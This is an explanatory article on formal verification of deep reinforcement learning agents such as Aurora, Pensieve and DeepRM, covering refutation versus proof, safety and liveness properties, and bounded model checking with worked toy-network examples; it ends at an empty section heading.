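# Refuting and proving properties of deep reinforcement learning agents: the early verification tools and their limits

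## Trained agents, verification queries and the loop between agent and environment

A deep reinforcement learning agent is a neural network that makes a sequence of decisions in an environment, such as how fast a computer should send data or which video quality to fetch next. Engineers train it by trial and error, with a numerical reward for decisions that turn out well. After training, they fix its weights and deploy it. Formal verification uses mathematical reasoning, carried out by a computer, to determine whether the agent's behaviour has a stated property, for example that a program controlling Internet traffic never slows down on a clear line. A single case in which the agent breaks the property refutes it, while a proof must show that no such case exists.

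The first tools for verifying deep reinforcement learning agents mostly refuted properties. Kazak, Barrett and colleagues (2019) introduced Verily in *Verifying Deep-RL-Driven Systems*. It was, to their knowledge, the first formal verification tool for deep reinforcement learning. Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues (2021) then introduced whiRL in *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems*. Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021) presented its successor, whiRL 2.0, in *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, and wrote that existing approaches "have focused on refuting properties, and not on proving that they hold". Schapira and Katz had worked on both earlier tools, so the criticism applied to their own work too. The statement is slightly too broad, since those tools did prove a few narrow properties, but most of their results were refutations.

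The difference matters to anyone deciding whether to deploy a learned controller on live traffic. A counterexample can immediately guide a repair. Eliyahu and colleagues suggest training the agent for longer, adding the failing case to its training data, or writing a rule that overrides the agent in that situation. After the repair, the operator still does not know whether the agent can fail in other cases. A search that finds no counterexample covers only the cases it searched, and ordinary testing has the same weakness. In their 2021 conference talk, Amir and colleagues quoted the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra on this limit of testing: "Testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs".

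### A network small enough to check by hand

The agents are feedforward networks, in which numbers flow from an input layer through one or more hidden layers to an output. Each unit (neuron) in a hidden layer computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and applies an activation function to the result. The most common activation function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged.

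Eliyahu and colleagues illustrate this with a toy network that has two inputs, two hidden layers of two neurons each, and one output. Its first hidden layer computes

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ + 1)
h₂ = ReLU(−5x₁ + x₂ + 2)

For the input (1, 1), h₁ = 4 and h₂ = ReLU(−2) = 0. Since h₂ is 0, it contributes nothing to the second hidden layer, where neuron g₁ receives −2h₁ + 1 = −7 and neuron g₂ receives 3h₁ − 3 = 9. So g₁ = ReLU(−7) = 0 and g₂ = ReLU(9) = 9, and the output is g₁ − 2g₂ = −18.

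A ReLU neuron outputs zero when it is off and passes its sum through unchanged when it is on. Once we know which neurons are on, the network reduces to a linear formula. Near the input (1, 1), h₁ and g₂ are on, h₂ and g₁ are off, and the output is −6x₁ − 12x₂.

### Verification queries

A verification query consists of a network N, a condition P on its input and a condition Q on its output. A network verifier is a program that decides whether some input x satisfies P(x) while the resulting output satisfies Q(N(x)). If such an input exists, the verifier returns SAT (for "satisfiable") and a concrete example; otherwise it returns UNSAT. Users normally write the negation of the behaviour they want into Q, so UNSAT means that the network behaves as wanted on every input that satisfies P.

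Suppose we want to check that the toy network's output is always positive. P then places no restriction on the input, and Q requires the output to be zero or less. The answer is SAT, with (1, 1) as one possible counterexample, because the output there is −18.

Now let P require both inputs to lie between 0.9 and 1.1, and let Q require the output to be positive. The same two neurons are on and the same two are off throughout this square, so the output is −6x₁ − 12x₂, which stays between −19.8 and −16.2. The output is never positive, so the answer is UNSAT. This calculation covers infinitely many inputs, which no number of test runs could do, and Kazak and colleagues give this as the main advantage of verification over testing and simulation.

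Over a larger region, neurons can switch on and off, so the verifier has to account for the combinations. Four ReLU neurons allow up to 16 on-off patterns, and n neurons allow up to 2ⁿ. Good solvers rule out most patterns without examining each one, but the general problem is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is quick to check, but a fast method for finding one whenever it exists would also make every problem in NP fast to solve, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

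The Verily and whiRL papers both cite *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced a solver for ReLU networks, for the result that verifying these networks is NP-complete. Because the inputs are real numbers, a counterexample is sure to be quick to check only if there is a limit on how many digits it can require. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) directly proved such a bound, which an earlier argument had left out. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) showed that the problem is already hard for networks with a single layer and simple conditions on input and output.

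These statements are about the worst case, and many queries take seconds. Kazak and colleagues also point out that the problem is decidable, meaning that some procedure always reaches an answer, whereas verifying ordinary hand-written programs is often undecidable. Eliyahu and colleagues estimated that the verifiers of 2021 could handle tens of thousands of neurons at most. Verily, whiRL and whiRL 2.0 all send their queries to Marabou, a verifier for networks built from piecewise-linear functions such as ReLU.

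### From single decisions to runs

Everything so far concerns one evaluation of a network, but an agent evaluates its network repeatedly in a loop. It observes the state of its environment and chooses an action, which affects what it observes next. During training, the agent also receives a reward at each step, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make the expected total of (usually discounted) future rewards as large as it can. The loop matters for verifying the finished agent because a fault may lie in a whole series of decisions that look harmless one at a time. For example, a video player does little harm by fetching one low-quality segment on a fast connection, but it fails at its job if it fetches every segment that way.

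To cover t consecutive decisions, the verifier must analyze t copies of the network together, which raises the worst case from 2ⁿ patterns to 2^(t·n). For an agent with 48 neurons, ten steps require a network of 480 neurons.

To say exactly which series are possible, the authors of whiRL and whiRL 2.0 describe agent and environment together as a transition system ⟨S, I, T⟩:

- S is the set of states. A state is an input that the network might receive, so if every input number has a lower and an upper bound, S is a box containing infinitely many points. (Amir and colleagues also store the network's output in each Aurora state, which makes good and bad states easier to define.)
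- I is the set of initial states, a subset of S.
- T is the set of possible steps. A pair (x, x′) belongs to T if the network, given x, chooses an action to which the environment can respond in such a way that the next input is x′.

A run is a sequence of states that starts in I and whose consecutive pairs all belong to T. The network is deterministic, so the same input always gives the same action. The environment is usually nondeterministic, so one state may have many successors, even infinitely many.

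T is the hardest of the three to write down, because nobody has an exact description of how the Internet will respond to a change in sending rate. The structure of the inputs helps a good deal. Many of these agents see a sliding window, a record of the last few observations. If the window holds ten records, a step from one state to the next looks like this:

(v₁, v₂, …, v₁₀) → (v₂, v₃, …, v₁₁)

At each step, the oldest of the ten records drops out, the other nine move along one place, and a new one enters at the end. Each record holds three numbers, so 27 of the 30 numbers in the new state carry over from the previous state and only three depend on the environment. This leaves the verifier far less to search.

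Eliyahu and colleagues define a step this way for their congestion-control agent, and add that the agent's chosen action must agree with the sending-rate information in the newest record. They do not model the link itself, so T may include responses that no real link would give. When an exact T is out of reach, they prefer an over-approximation, a model that allows every real step and possibly some unreal ones. Proofs that use an over-approximation remain sound, but it can cause false alarms.

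### Aurora, Pensieve and DeepRM

Most of the early results concern three agents from computer networking, chosen partly for convenience. Their neural networks are small, and experts in the field had chosen inputs with a plain meaning. A condition such as "the line is clear" can therefore be written as ranges for a few numbers, whereas it is hard to specify which arrays of pixels show a pedestrian.

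**Aurora** controls congestion on the Internet, where many senders share each link without information about one another, and the network delays or drops data if they send too much in total. Jay, Rotman and colleagues (2018), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Perspective on Internet Congestion Control*, trained Aurora to choose a sender's rate from three statistics that the sender can measure. The latency gradient shows whether delays are growing or shrinking. The latency ratio divides the current average delay by the lowest average seen so far on the connection, and the sending ratio divides packets sent by packets acknowledged. On an uncongested link, the gradient is close to 0 and both ratios are close to 1. Aurora's neural network has a single output, a. If a is positive or zero, the sender multiplies its rate by 1 + 0.025a, so an output of 1 raises the rate by 2.5 per cent. If a is negative,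 the sender divides its rate by 1 − 0.025a.

Aurora also shows why an operator might want more than test results. Jay and colleagues trained it on simulated links with capacities between 1.2 and 6 megabits per second, and it performed well on links from 1 to 128 megabits per second. It did poorly on links with a one-millisecond delay, because the test set-up added timing noise that was absent from training. Its designers listed safety among the obstacles to adoption. Aurora remains a reference point for research. *Fair-Aurora* (2026) credits it with using 93 per cent of a link of varying capacity, nearly 30 percentage points more than CUBIC, a standard hand-designed method.

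The original Aurora network has two hidden layers, of 32 and 16 neurons, with smooth hyperbolic tangent activations. Marabou could not handle these, so Eliyahu and colleagues substituted ReLU and retrained the network, which then earned similar rewards. Amir and colleagues describe the version they verified as having 30 inputs (ten records of three statistics) and one hidden layer of 48 ReLU neurons. Results about this version therefore apply to a close variant of the published Aurora. Every state in S is an initial state, since a congestion controller should cope from any starting point. The earlier work on Verily used Custard, another controller by Aurora's designers.

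**Pensieve** chooses video quality. A streaming service cuts each video into segments of about four seconds and stores every segment at several bitrates, from which the player picks one. If the bitrate is too high, the player's buffer of downloaded video empties and playback stalls. Mao, Netravali and Alizadeh (2017) explain in *Neural Adaptive Video Streaming with Pensieve* that a high bitrate can also drain the buffer enough to force the player to fetch later segments at low quality.

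With six bitrates available, Pensieve's network receives 25 numbers: the download speeds and download times of the last eight segments, the next segment's size at each bitrate, the amount of video in the buffer, the number of segments left and the last bitrate chosen. It outputs a probability for each bitrate, and for verification Eliyahu and colleagues took the bitrate with the highest score. They count 384 neurons in the network, the most of the three agents. Here too each step shifts the history by one, but it also lowers the count of remaining segments, so no state can recur and every run ends when the video does. Runs begin just after the first segment has arrived, with the rest of the history set to zero.

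**DeepRM** assigns jobs to a computing cluster. *Resource Management with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2016) represents the agent's input as a set of small images. One image per resource, such as processors or memory, shows which parts are in use over the coming time steps. Others show what each waiting job needs and for how long, and a backlog counts the jobs that don't fit in the queue. The agent can either schedule one of the queued jobs or wait. Time does not advance while it schedules jobs that fit, only when it waits or picks a job for which there is no room, so a step of the transition system need not be a time step. The version in the whiRL experiments has five places in the queue, and therefore six actions, and a cluster with 10 units of processor and 10 of memory.

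DeepRM's original network has only 20 hidden neurons but 89,451 parameters, nearly all of them weights connecting the input images to those neurons. This implies about 4,460 input numbers. The small number of neurons helps a verifier because the number of possible on-off patterns grows with the number of neurons, not the number of weights. The images make verification harder, though. Kazak and colleagues found that infinitely many inputs can describe the same situation, such as a half-busy processor, so they had to set upper and lower bounds on the input values to define each situation.

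## What counts as refuting a property and what counts as proving it

The kind of run that breaks a property depends on the kind of property. Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, distinguished safety properties, which state that something will not happen, from liveness properties, which state that something must happen. Lamport wrote about programs that run several processes at once, but the distinction applies to any system that moves from state to state, including an agent in its environment.

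### Safety, liveness and bounded liveness

A safety property requires that the system never reach a bad state. The user describes the bad states, and a run breaks the property as soon as it contains one. Eliyahu and colleagues wrote such a property for Aurora on a link that loses many packets while delays stay low, which happens when the link has little room to queue packets. Aurora should then lower its rate. A state is bad if it meets all of these conditions:

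- the ten latency gradients lie between −0.01 and 0.01;
- the ten latency ratios lie between 1 and 1.01;
- the ten sending ratios are at least 2, meaning that at most half of the packets get through;
- the network's output is zero or positive, so Aurora keeps or raises its rate.

Alpern and Schneider made the idea exact in *Defining Liveness* (1985). They treat a property as the set of infinite sequences of states that satisfy it. If a system stops, they repeat its last state forever. A property is a safety property if every sequence that breaks it has a finite opening part that no continuation can repair. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) calls this part a "bad prefix", which is the established term.

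A liveness property requires that the system eventually reach a good state. For example, if network conditions stay excellent, Aurora should eventually raise its rate. Eliyahu and colleagues count a state as good if the output is positive or conditions are not excellent. A run therefore violates the property only if conditions stay excellent forever and Aurora never raises its rate.

No finite part of a run can violate a liveness property. However long Aurora has kept its rate down, it might still raise the rate at the next step. Alpern and Schneider define a liveness property as one for which every finite sequence of states has some continuation that satisfies the property. That continuation need not be one the agent would produce.

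A finite search can still refute a liveness property by finding a loop. If a run returns to an earlier state without having visited a good one, the network will make the same choices again and the environment may respond the same way, so the run can repeat the loop forever. Eliyahu and colleagues search for such loops. They acknowledge that a system with infinitely many states can also avoid good states forever without repeating any state, and their search cannot detect such a violation.

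Amir and colleagues use a slightly stronger definition, in which good states must keep recurring. For Aurora the two definitions agree, because every state is an initial state. If some run stopped visiting good states, the part after its last good state would itself be a run with no good states.

A specification usually needs both safety and liveness properties. *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design* (2020) points out that code that does nothing satisfies every safety specification. A congestion controller that never raised its rate would never overload a link by speeding up, but it would be useless. Alpern and Schneider defined a property as a set of infinite sequences and proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For instance, "the video plays to the end without stalling" combines "playback never stalls" with "the video eventually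 ends".

Bounded liveness adds a deadline to liveness. Eliyahu and colleagues introduced it for systems such as Pensieve, in which no run can loop. They fix two numbers, l and k, and a run of k states violates the property if none of its states from position l to position k is good. In their Pensieve example, the player should choose a bitrate above the lowest before the deadline if the buffer holds at least four seconds of video and each past segment took less than four seconds to download.

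They treat bounded liveness as a separate class from safety and liveness, since no single state in the run has to be bad. By Alpern and Schneider's definition it is a safety property, because nothing that happens after a missed deadline can repair the failure. *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design* also classes "a result within two seconds" as safety, and adds that people usually want such a deadline because "eventually" is not very useful. If the state includes a counter of the steps since the last good state, a missed deadline becomes an ordinary bad state. Amir and colleagues treat all of Pensieve's relevant properties as safety properties, reasoning that every download ends.

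### Refutation, bounded guarantee and proof

Let Rₖ be the set of all states that appear in runs of at most k states. R₁ is the set of initial states, and each set contains the one before it. For a safety property, there are three results to keep apart:

- A **refutation** shows that Rₖ contains a bad state for some k, by giving a real run that reaches it.
- A **bounded guarantee** shows that Rₖ contains no bad state for one particular k.
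- A **proof** shows that Rₖ contains no bad state for any k, given the stated model of the environment.

A refutation of a liveness property is an infinite run that never visits a good state, usually given as a loop. A bounded guarantee rules out such loops among runs of at most k states. A proof rules out every infinite run that never visits a good state, whether or not it loops.

A refutation is easy to check by evaluating the network on each state of the run and confirming that each step is possible. If a safety property is false, some finite run violates it, so a tool that tries k = 1, 2, 3 and so on will eventually find that run, provided that the verifier can answer each query and there is no time limit. If the property is true, every query returns UNSAT, but these answers alone never prove the property, however many values of k the tool tries.

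*Safety Verification and Refutation by k-invariants and k-induction* (Brain, Joshi and colleagues, 2015) describes the same imbalance in ordinary software. Bounded model checking, which searches through runs of limited length, finds counterexamples to all false safety properties if given enough time and resources, but it can prove only a small proportion of the true ones.

A bounded guarantee for k = 10 therefore gives no information about the eleventh state. For example, a system that counts its own states and fails when the count reaches 11 passes every check up to k = 10. Eliyahu and colleagues searched for a loop in which Aurora keeps its rate unchanged forever on a clear line, and found none for k up to 10. Their search did not rule out a longer loop.

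A bounded guarantee amounts to a proof in systems where every run ends within k states, because there is nothing further to check. Eliyahu and colleagues searched for runs in which Pensieve, on a very slow connection, downloads a whole short video above the lowest bitrate. A query of length k represents a video of k + 1 segments, the first of which is already downloaded. They found no such runs for k from 2 to 8, which proves, under the assumptions of their model, that none exist for videos of 12 to 36 seconds. Few people stream videos that short, however. Amir and colleagues call the assumption that runs end after very few steps "very strong", and note that most real systems run for many steps or without end.

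The search is also complete if the sets stop growing. If Rₖ₊₁ equals Rₖ, no later step will add a new state. In a system with finitely many states, this must happen eventually, though perhaps only after far more steps than a computer can handle. Aurora and Pensieve have infinitely many states, so the sets may never stop growing.

### One query that covers runs of any length

A network verifier can prove some properties without searching through runs. Suppose a property concerns a single decision, and the verifier returns UNSAT for the set S of all allowed inputs. Then S contains no bad state, and since every state in every run belongs to S, no run of any length can reach one. This argument does not use the transition relation T, so the result holds however the environment responds, as long as the inputs stay within S.

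The toy network from the previous section shows how this works. Its neuron h₂ was zero in that example, so its outgoing weights did not matter. With both of them set to 1, the rest of the network is

g₁ = ReLU(−2h₁ + h₂ + 1)
g₂ = ReLU(3h₁ + h₂ − 3)
output = g₁ − 2g₂

Raising h₁ can only lower g₁ and raise g₂, so it never increases the output. The output is therefore highest when h₁ = 0, where it equals h₂ + 1 − 2·ReLU(h₂ − 3). This expression rises to 4 at h₂ = 3 and falls beyond it. The input (−0.4, −1) gives h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 3, so the maximum is 4.

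Eliyahu and colleagues run their toy network in a loop. Both inputs stay between −1 and 1, and at each step they rise by at most ½ if the output is positive and fall by at most ½ otherwise. To check that the output is always below 10, they join three copies of the network into one query (k = 3). They note that an UNSAT result would rule out counterexamples only for k = 3, after which a user might try a larger k. A single copy would have been enough, because the output never exceeds 4 for any inputs between −1 and 1, so it stays below 10 at every step of every run.

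The claim "output below 3" is false at (−0.4, −1), and if a run can start there, that input refutes the claim. If runs can start only elsewhere in the square, the input refutes the claim only if some run reaches it. An UNSAT answer over all of S therefore always proves the property, but a SAT answer refutes it only if a run can reach the state found. In Aurora every state is an initial state, so one query either proves or refutes any safety property defined by a set of bad states.

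In *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) call checking single decisions "step-wise" verification and consider it the most mature branch of the field. They also warn that small errors can build up over a long run and cause a failure even when each decision passes its check. In the toy example, limiting each output to 4 does not stop the sum of the outputs from growing without bound. Similarly, no limit on Aurora's individual rate changes could show that it eventually speeds up on a clear line.

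### Soundness, completeness and over-approximation

A verification method is sound if every property it reports as holding does hold. It is complete if it can prove every property that holds. An unsound method may therefore accept an agent that violates the property, and a sound but incomplete method may give no answer for an agent that satisfies it.

Marzari and colleagues list Marabou as sound and complete for single decisions. This does not make whiRL, which relies on Marabou, complete for runs, because even if Marabou answers each query of length k correctly, a violation may take more steps than the largest k tried. Eliyahu and colleagues therefore call their bounded search incomplete.

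Soundness also depends on the model of the environment. If the model is an over-approximation, it includes every step the real system can take, so every real run is also a run of the model. A proof that no run of the model breaks the property therefore holds for the real system too. But the model may also include steps the real system can't take, and a counterexample that relies on one is spurious.

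Aurora's model, for example, does not require packet losses to fall after the sender slows down. The verifier could therefore return a run in which Aurora cuts its rate repeatedly and losses stay just as high. Someone would then have to decide whether any real link behaves like that. If none does, the run does not refute the property, which remains open until verification with a tighter model settles it.

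Testing on a live link has the opposite weakness: every failure it finds is real, but it cannot rule out others. For the runs that a query covers, the answers mean the following:

| Model of the environment | SAT | UNSAT |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Real counterexample | No real violation |
| Allows extra steps | Possibly spurious | No real violation |
| Leaves out some real steps | Real counterexample | Real violations still possible |

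Amir and colleagues use over-approximation to simplify queries. The user names input fields that seem irrelevant, such as the five oldest of Aurora's ten records, and whiRL 2.0 lets those fields take any value. Each state of the simplified system stands for many original states, and it can step to another simplified state whenever any of its original states can step to any of the other's. If the simplified query returns UNSAT, the property holds for the full system. If it returns a spurious counterexample, the tool goes back to the original query.

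Many verifiers also over-approximate the network itself. One common method calculates a range for each neuron from the ranges of the neurons before it. For the toy network on the square from −1 to 1, h₁ lies between 0 and 4 and h₂ between 0 and 8. Treating these ranges as independent puts g₁ between 0 and 9 and g₂ between 0 and 17, so the output lies between −34 and 9. These bounds prove "output below 10" but not "output below 5", which is also true. They are too loose because the calculation allows g₁ to be high while g₂ is low, although the values that make g₁ high, h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 8, also make g₂ high.

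Marzari and colleagues describe the standard remedy, which is to split the input region into smaller parts and calculate tighter ranges for each. In the worst case, the number of parts grows exponentially. Until the ranges are tight enough, the user cannot tell whether the property is false or merely unproved. Brain and colleagues describe the same problem for over-approximation in ordinary software. Ranges can occasionally refute a property, because if every output in the calculated range violates it, the real outputs must violate it too.

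### Proofs about the wrong model or the wrong property

A proof holds for the real system only if the model includes everything the real system can do. Amir and colleagues proved that Pensieve lowers its video quality on a poor connection, assuming four-second segments that each take between 4 and 15 seconds to download. They checked download times in steps of 0.1 seconds. These assumptions are realistic for many slow connections, but the proof does not apply if one segment takes 20 seconds.

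A refutation also depends on how the system is modeled. Eliyahu and colleagues caution that some of the systems they studied already have rules that override the network when it might choose badly, so a counterexample that is real for the network alone might never occur in the full system. They suggest that users could add these rules to the transition relation to verify the whole system.

The formula for the property can also be wrong, in which case the verifier may answer the query correctly without settling the intended question. In *Verification and Interpretation-Driven Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework*, Yang, Zheng and Chen (2024) used their own tool, Reinfier, to recheck four Aurora properties from the whiRL papers. Three results agreed. The fourth property was that Aurora eventually lowers its rate if heavy packet loss persists while delays stay low. Amir and colleagues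 had reported a proof of it, but Reinfier found it false. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to an incorrect encoding in whiRL, and write that whiRL's authors confirmed the mistake. In Reinfier's encoding, the property held only after Yang and colleagues raised the minimum sending ratio from 2 to about 50, where roughly one packet in fifty gets through.

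## Bounded model checking: searching runs of limited length

Verily and whiRL search for runs that break a property by fixing a length k and using one network-verifier query to check whether such a run of k states exists. This method, bounded model checking, comes from chip design. Earlier tools computed the set of all states a circuit could reach and stored it as a diagram, which could outgrow the computer's memory. In *Symbolic Model Checking without BDDs* (1999), Biere, Cimatti and colleagues instead wrote a logical formula that can be made true only if a counterexample of length k exists. They gave it to a SAT solver, a program that searches for true-or-false values that make a formula true.

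Most of the relevant chip makers adopted the method within three years, alongside their older tools, according to *Bounded Model Checking* (Biere, Cimatti and colleagues, 2003). It typically worked for runs of up to 60 or 80 clock cycles, though Compaq's engineers reached 144 when searching for bugs in the memory system of an Alpha microprocessor. The inventors' web page, also called *Bounded Model Checking*, credits Daniel Kroening and Flavio Lerda with extending the method to software.

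### Copying the network

To cover a whole run in one query, Eliyahu and colleagues build a larger network that contains all k evaluations side by side, a construction known as unrolling:

1. Make k copies of the agent's network, all with the same weights.
2. Give each copy its own inputs. The inputs of copy i are the state xᵢ, and its output is the agent's decision in that state.
3. Require the first state, x₁, to be an initial state.
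4. Require each state to follow from the one before it by a step that the transition relation T allows.
5. Require at least one of the k states to be bad.

The third and fourth requirements form the input condition P, and the fifth forms the output condition Q. Only these conditions link the copies. Because the next state depends on the agent's previous decision, P must include outputs as well as inputs, which Marabou allows.

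If the verifier returns SAT, it also returns values for all k states, which form a run that breaks the property. The starting state and the environment's responses are both unknowns, so UNSAT means that no starting state leads to a bad state within k states under any series of responses allowed by T.

Most network verifiers accept only linear or piecewise-linear conditions, joined by "and", "or" and "not". Pensieve's inputs include the download speed and download time of each past segment, which multiply to give the segment's size. A product of two unknowns is not linear, so such verifiers cannot express this relation. Eliyahu and colleagues therefore fixed one of the two values in each query, which means an UNSAT answer covers only runs with that value.

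### The three queries

All three queries begin by requiring the k states to form a run:

Run(x₁, …, xₖ) = I(x₁) ∧ T(x₁, x₂) ∧ … ∧ T(xₖ₋₁, xₖ)

Here ∧ means "and", I(x) means that x is an initial state, and T(x, x′) means that the system can step from x to x′. In the formulas below, ∨ means "or", ¬ means "not", B(x) means that x is bad, and G(x) means that x is good. Kazak and colleagues gave the first two queries for Verily in 2019, and Eliyahu and colleagues added the third.

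**Safety.** The verifier looks for states x₁, …, xₖ such that

Run(x₁, …, xₖ) ∧ (B(x₁) ∨ … ∨ B(xₖ))

The bad state may come anywhere in the run, but the run must have exactly k states. If the second state is bad, the query for k = 5 finds it only if the run can continue for three more steps. Biere and colleagues avoided this problem in 1999 by requiring every state to have a successor. Pensieve's runs end when the video does, so the safe approach is to try every k from 1 upwards.

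Trying every k in turn also makes each query simpler. Brain and colleagues point out for software that if all the shorter searches found no bad state, the next query can be written to assume that the earlier states are not bad and test only the last. Kazak and colleagues also suggested reusing the solver's work from smaller values of k, but in 2019 they knew of nobody who had done this for neural networks.

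**Liveness.** The verifier looks for a run that contains no good state and ends in a state it has already visited:

Run(x₁, …, xₖ) ∧ ¬G(x₁) ∧ … ∧ ¬G(xₖ) ∧ (xₖ = x₁ ∨ … ∨ xₖ = xₖ₋₁)

The last part requires the loop. Biere and colleagues illustrated this with a three-bit memory that should empty itself. Each step moves the bits one place and should bring in a 0, but by mistake it brings in a 1. Once the memory holds 111, further steps leave it unchanged, so a short search finds a loop in which the memory is never empty.

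Reinfier, which gave a different result from whiRL 2.0 on one Aurora property, handles loops differently. The formula that Yang and colleagues print defines a liveness violation as a run that has no good state and never repeats a state. Such a run could still reach a good state at its next step, so by itself it shows only that the good state can come late. This leaves some doubt about their result that Aurora can go forever without slowing down under heavy packet loss, although the whiRL team did confirm a mistake in its own papers.

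**Bounded liveness.** The third query drops the loop and sets a deadline:

Run(x₁, …, xₖ) ∧ ¬G(xₗ) ∧ … ∧ ¬G(xₖ)

No state from position l to the end of the run is allowed to be good. Eliyahu and colleagues needed this form for Pensieve, where no state can recur, so the liveness query would return UNSAT however badly the player behaved.

### The toy network in three copies

Eliyahu and colleagues demonstrate unrolling on their toy network, with k = 3 and the property that the output stays below 10. The unrolled network has six inputs and three outputs, y₁, y₂ and y₃. The condition P keeps all six inputs between −1 and 1. It also lets the inputs rise by at most ½ from one copy of the network to the next if the earlier copy's output is positive, and fall by at most ½ otherwise. Runs may start anywhere in the square from −1 to 1, so P places no further condition on the first state. Q is y₁ ≥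 10 ∨ y₂ ≥ 10 ∨ y₃ ≥ 10. The answer is UNSAT because the output never exceeds 4.

A stricter property shows why the choice of k matters. Suppose that every run starts at (1, 1) and that the output should stay below 3. The output at (1, 1) is −18, so the inputs can only fall, and by at most ½ per step. After two steps, both inputs are still zero or more, and the output is negative everywhere in that part of the square. The queries for k = 1, 2 and 3 therefore all return UNSAT. For k = 4 the verifier can find this run:

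| State | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | (1, 1) | −18 |
| x₂ | (½, ½) | −9 |
| x₃ | (0, 0) | −3 |
| x₄ | (−½, −½) | 3 |

The property is false, but a user who stopped at k = 3 would have seen no sign of it.

The same network can illustrate the liveness query. Let runs start anywhere again, and call a state good if its output is above 3. The rules allow a step of size zero, so the system can stay at (0, 0) forever with an output of −3, and the query for k = 2 finds this loop. To model inputs that never stand still, we can require both inputs to move by exactly ½ at every step. The query for k = 2 then returns UNSAT, but the query for k = 3 still finds a loop, from (0, 0) to (−½, −½) and back, with outputs of −3 and 3.

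### What each extra step costs

The query grows slowly, because each extra step adds one more copy of the network and one more set of conditions. The worst-case number of on-off patterns grows much faster, from 2ⁿ for one copy to 2^(t·n) for t copies, because every pattern in one copy can in principle occur with every pattern in the others. For the toy network, three copies raise the maximum from 16 patterns to 4,096. For Aurora's 48 neurons, ten copies raise it from about 3 × 10¹⁴ to about 3 × 10¹⁴⁴.

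A solver can often rule out most of these patterns by calculating the range of each neuron's input. In the toy runs that start at (1, 1), the first copy's inputs are known, so the states of all four neurons are too. In the second copy, both inputs lie between ½ and 1, so h₁ and g₂ must be on and g₁ must be off, and only h₂ is undecided. In the third copy, the inputs lie between 0 and 1, and both h₂ and g₁ are undecided. That leaves three undecided neurons out of twelve, so the solver has to examine at most eight patterns instead of 4,096.

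The example also shows why these ranges help less in longer runs. The environment can respond in more than one way at each step, so the ranges of possible inputs widen from one copy of the network to the next and fix fewer neurons as active or inactive. If runs can start in any state, as in Aurora, even the first copy has wide input ranges unless the property narrows them.

The sliding window also reduces the search. Ten separate copies of Aurora's network would have 300 inputs, but with the window, each copy after the first adds only three new inputs, for a total of 57. Amir and colleagues kept this constraint in whiRL 2.0 and combined it with methods for tightening ranges.

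Loops reduce the number of unknowns even further. If Aurora returns to its starting state after two steps, the window has moved along by two places but looks the same as before, so each record must equal the one two places later. Eliyahu and colleagues therefore search for histories of the form (u, v, u, v, …, u, v), where u and v are records. Such a history has six unknown numbers instead of 30. A one-step loop requires all ten records to be identical, which leaves three unknown numbers.

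None of this reduces the number of neurons, which grows by 48 with each copy of Aurora's network. The worst-case running time therefore remains exponential, and one of whiRL's Aurora queries at k = 9 had not finished after 24 hours.

### Why a longer search need not become a proof

If a system has finitely many states, finding no violation in runs up to a certain length proves that the property holds. Biere and colleagues call this length the completeness threshold in their 2003 survey. For a safety property, it is the number of steps in the shortest path to the most distant reachable state.

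This length can be enormous, because a circuit with n bits of memory has up to 2ⁿ states. It is also hard to calculate, because the solver would have to show that for every long route to a state there is a shorter one, and a plain SAT query cannot express "for every … there is". A SAT solver can instead look for the longest run that never repeats a state. The length of that run is always long enough to check, but it may be far longer than necessary. For example, if every state can step directly to every other, one step is enough to reach any of them, but the longest run without repetition visits them all.

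In their 1999 experiments, Biere and colleagues checked a circuit that rotates the contents of a set of registers. They could prove that its longest run without repetition was as long as the number of registers, so their bounded search gave a full proof. They had no such limit for a circuit that shares a resource among several users, so they could show only that no counterexample existed at the two lengths they tried, 5 and 10. According to the 2003 survey, the method cannot prove the absence of errors in most realistic cases.

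With a continuous state space, there may be no threshold. For example, if a system's state is a single number that starts at 1 and halves at every step, each step reaches a new state (½, ¼ and so on), so no value of k covers them all.

A system with infinitely many states can still have a threshold. Every Aurora state is initial, so k = 1 is enough for safety properties. This does not help with liveness, because a run can be of any length without repeating a state. On a clear line, the latency gradient can take any value between −0.01 and 0.01, so Aurora's model allows the environment to supply a slightly different value at every step. A real computer stores each number with limited precision and so has finitely many states. But if each of Aurora's 30 inputs takes 32 bits, there are up to 2⁹⁶⁰ states, and the resulting limit on k is too large to be useful.

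The halving system also shows how the search can miss a liveness violation. If the good state is 0, the property "eventually good" is false, because the system never reaches 0. But its only run never repeats a state, so the search for loops returns UNSAT for every k. This could not happen in a finite system, because a long enough run must return to an earlier state. Eliyahu and colleagues left violations of this kind to future work.

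### When a bounded query does prove liveness

The bounded liveness query with l = 1 is an important exception. It searches for a run of k states with no good state. If the answer is UNSAT and runs do not stop early, every run reaches a good state within its first k states. This proves the liveness property for runs of any length, as Biere and colleagues explain in the 2003 survey.

For the toy network with steps of exactly ½, suppose every run starts at (1, 1) and a state is good if its output is positive. For k = 3 the answer is SAT, because the first three outputs are −18, −9 and −3. This does not refute the property, since the run may still reach a good state. The fourth output is 3, so for k = 4 the answer is UNSAT and the property is proved.

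A user can run this query alongside the search for loops and increase k until one of them succeeds. In a finite system, one eventually must, because either some run avoids good states forever, which implies a loop with no good states, or there is some k for which every run of k states contains a good one. In the halving system, neither ever succeeds, because there is no such loop and for every k there is a run of k states with no good one.

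Because Aurora's runs can start in any state, its deadline query with l = 1 is the same query that whiRL 2.0 later used to prove liveness properties by k-induction.

Safety properties have no equivalent shortcut. Extending a bounded guarantee to runs of any length takes a further argument, such as one showing that safe states lead only to safe states. In *Bounded Model Checking and Induction: From Refutation to Verification*, de Moura, Rueß and Sorea added such an argument to bounded search for systems with infinitely many states.

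## The early verification tools and what they found

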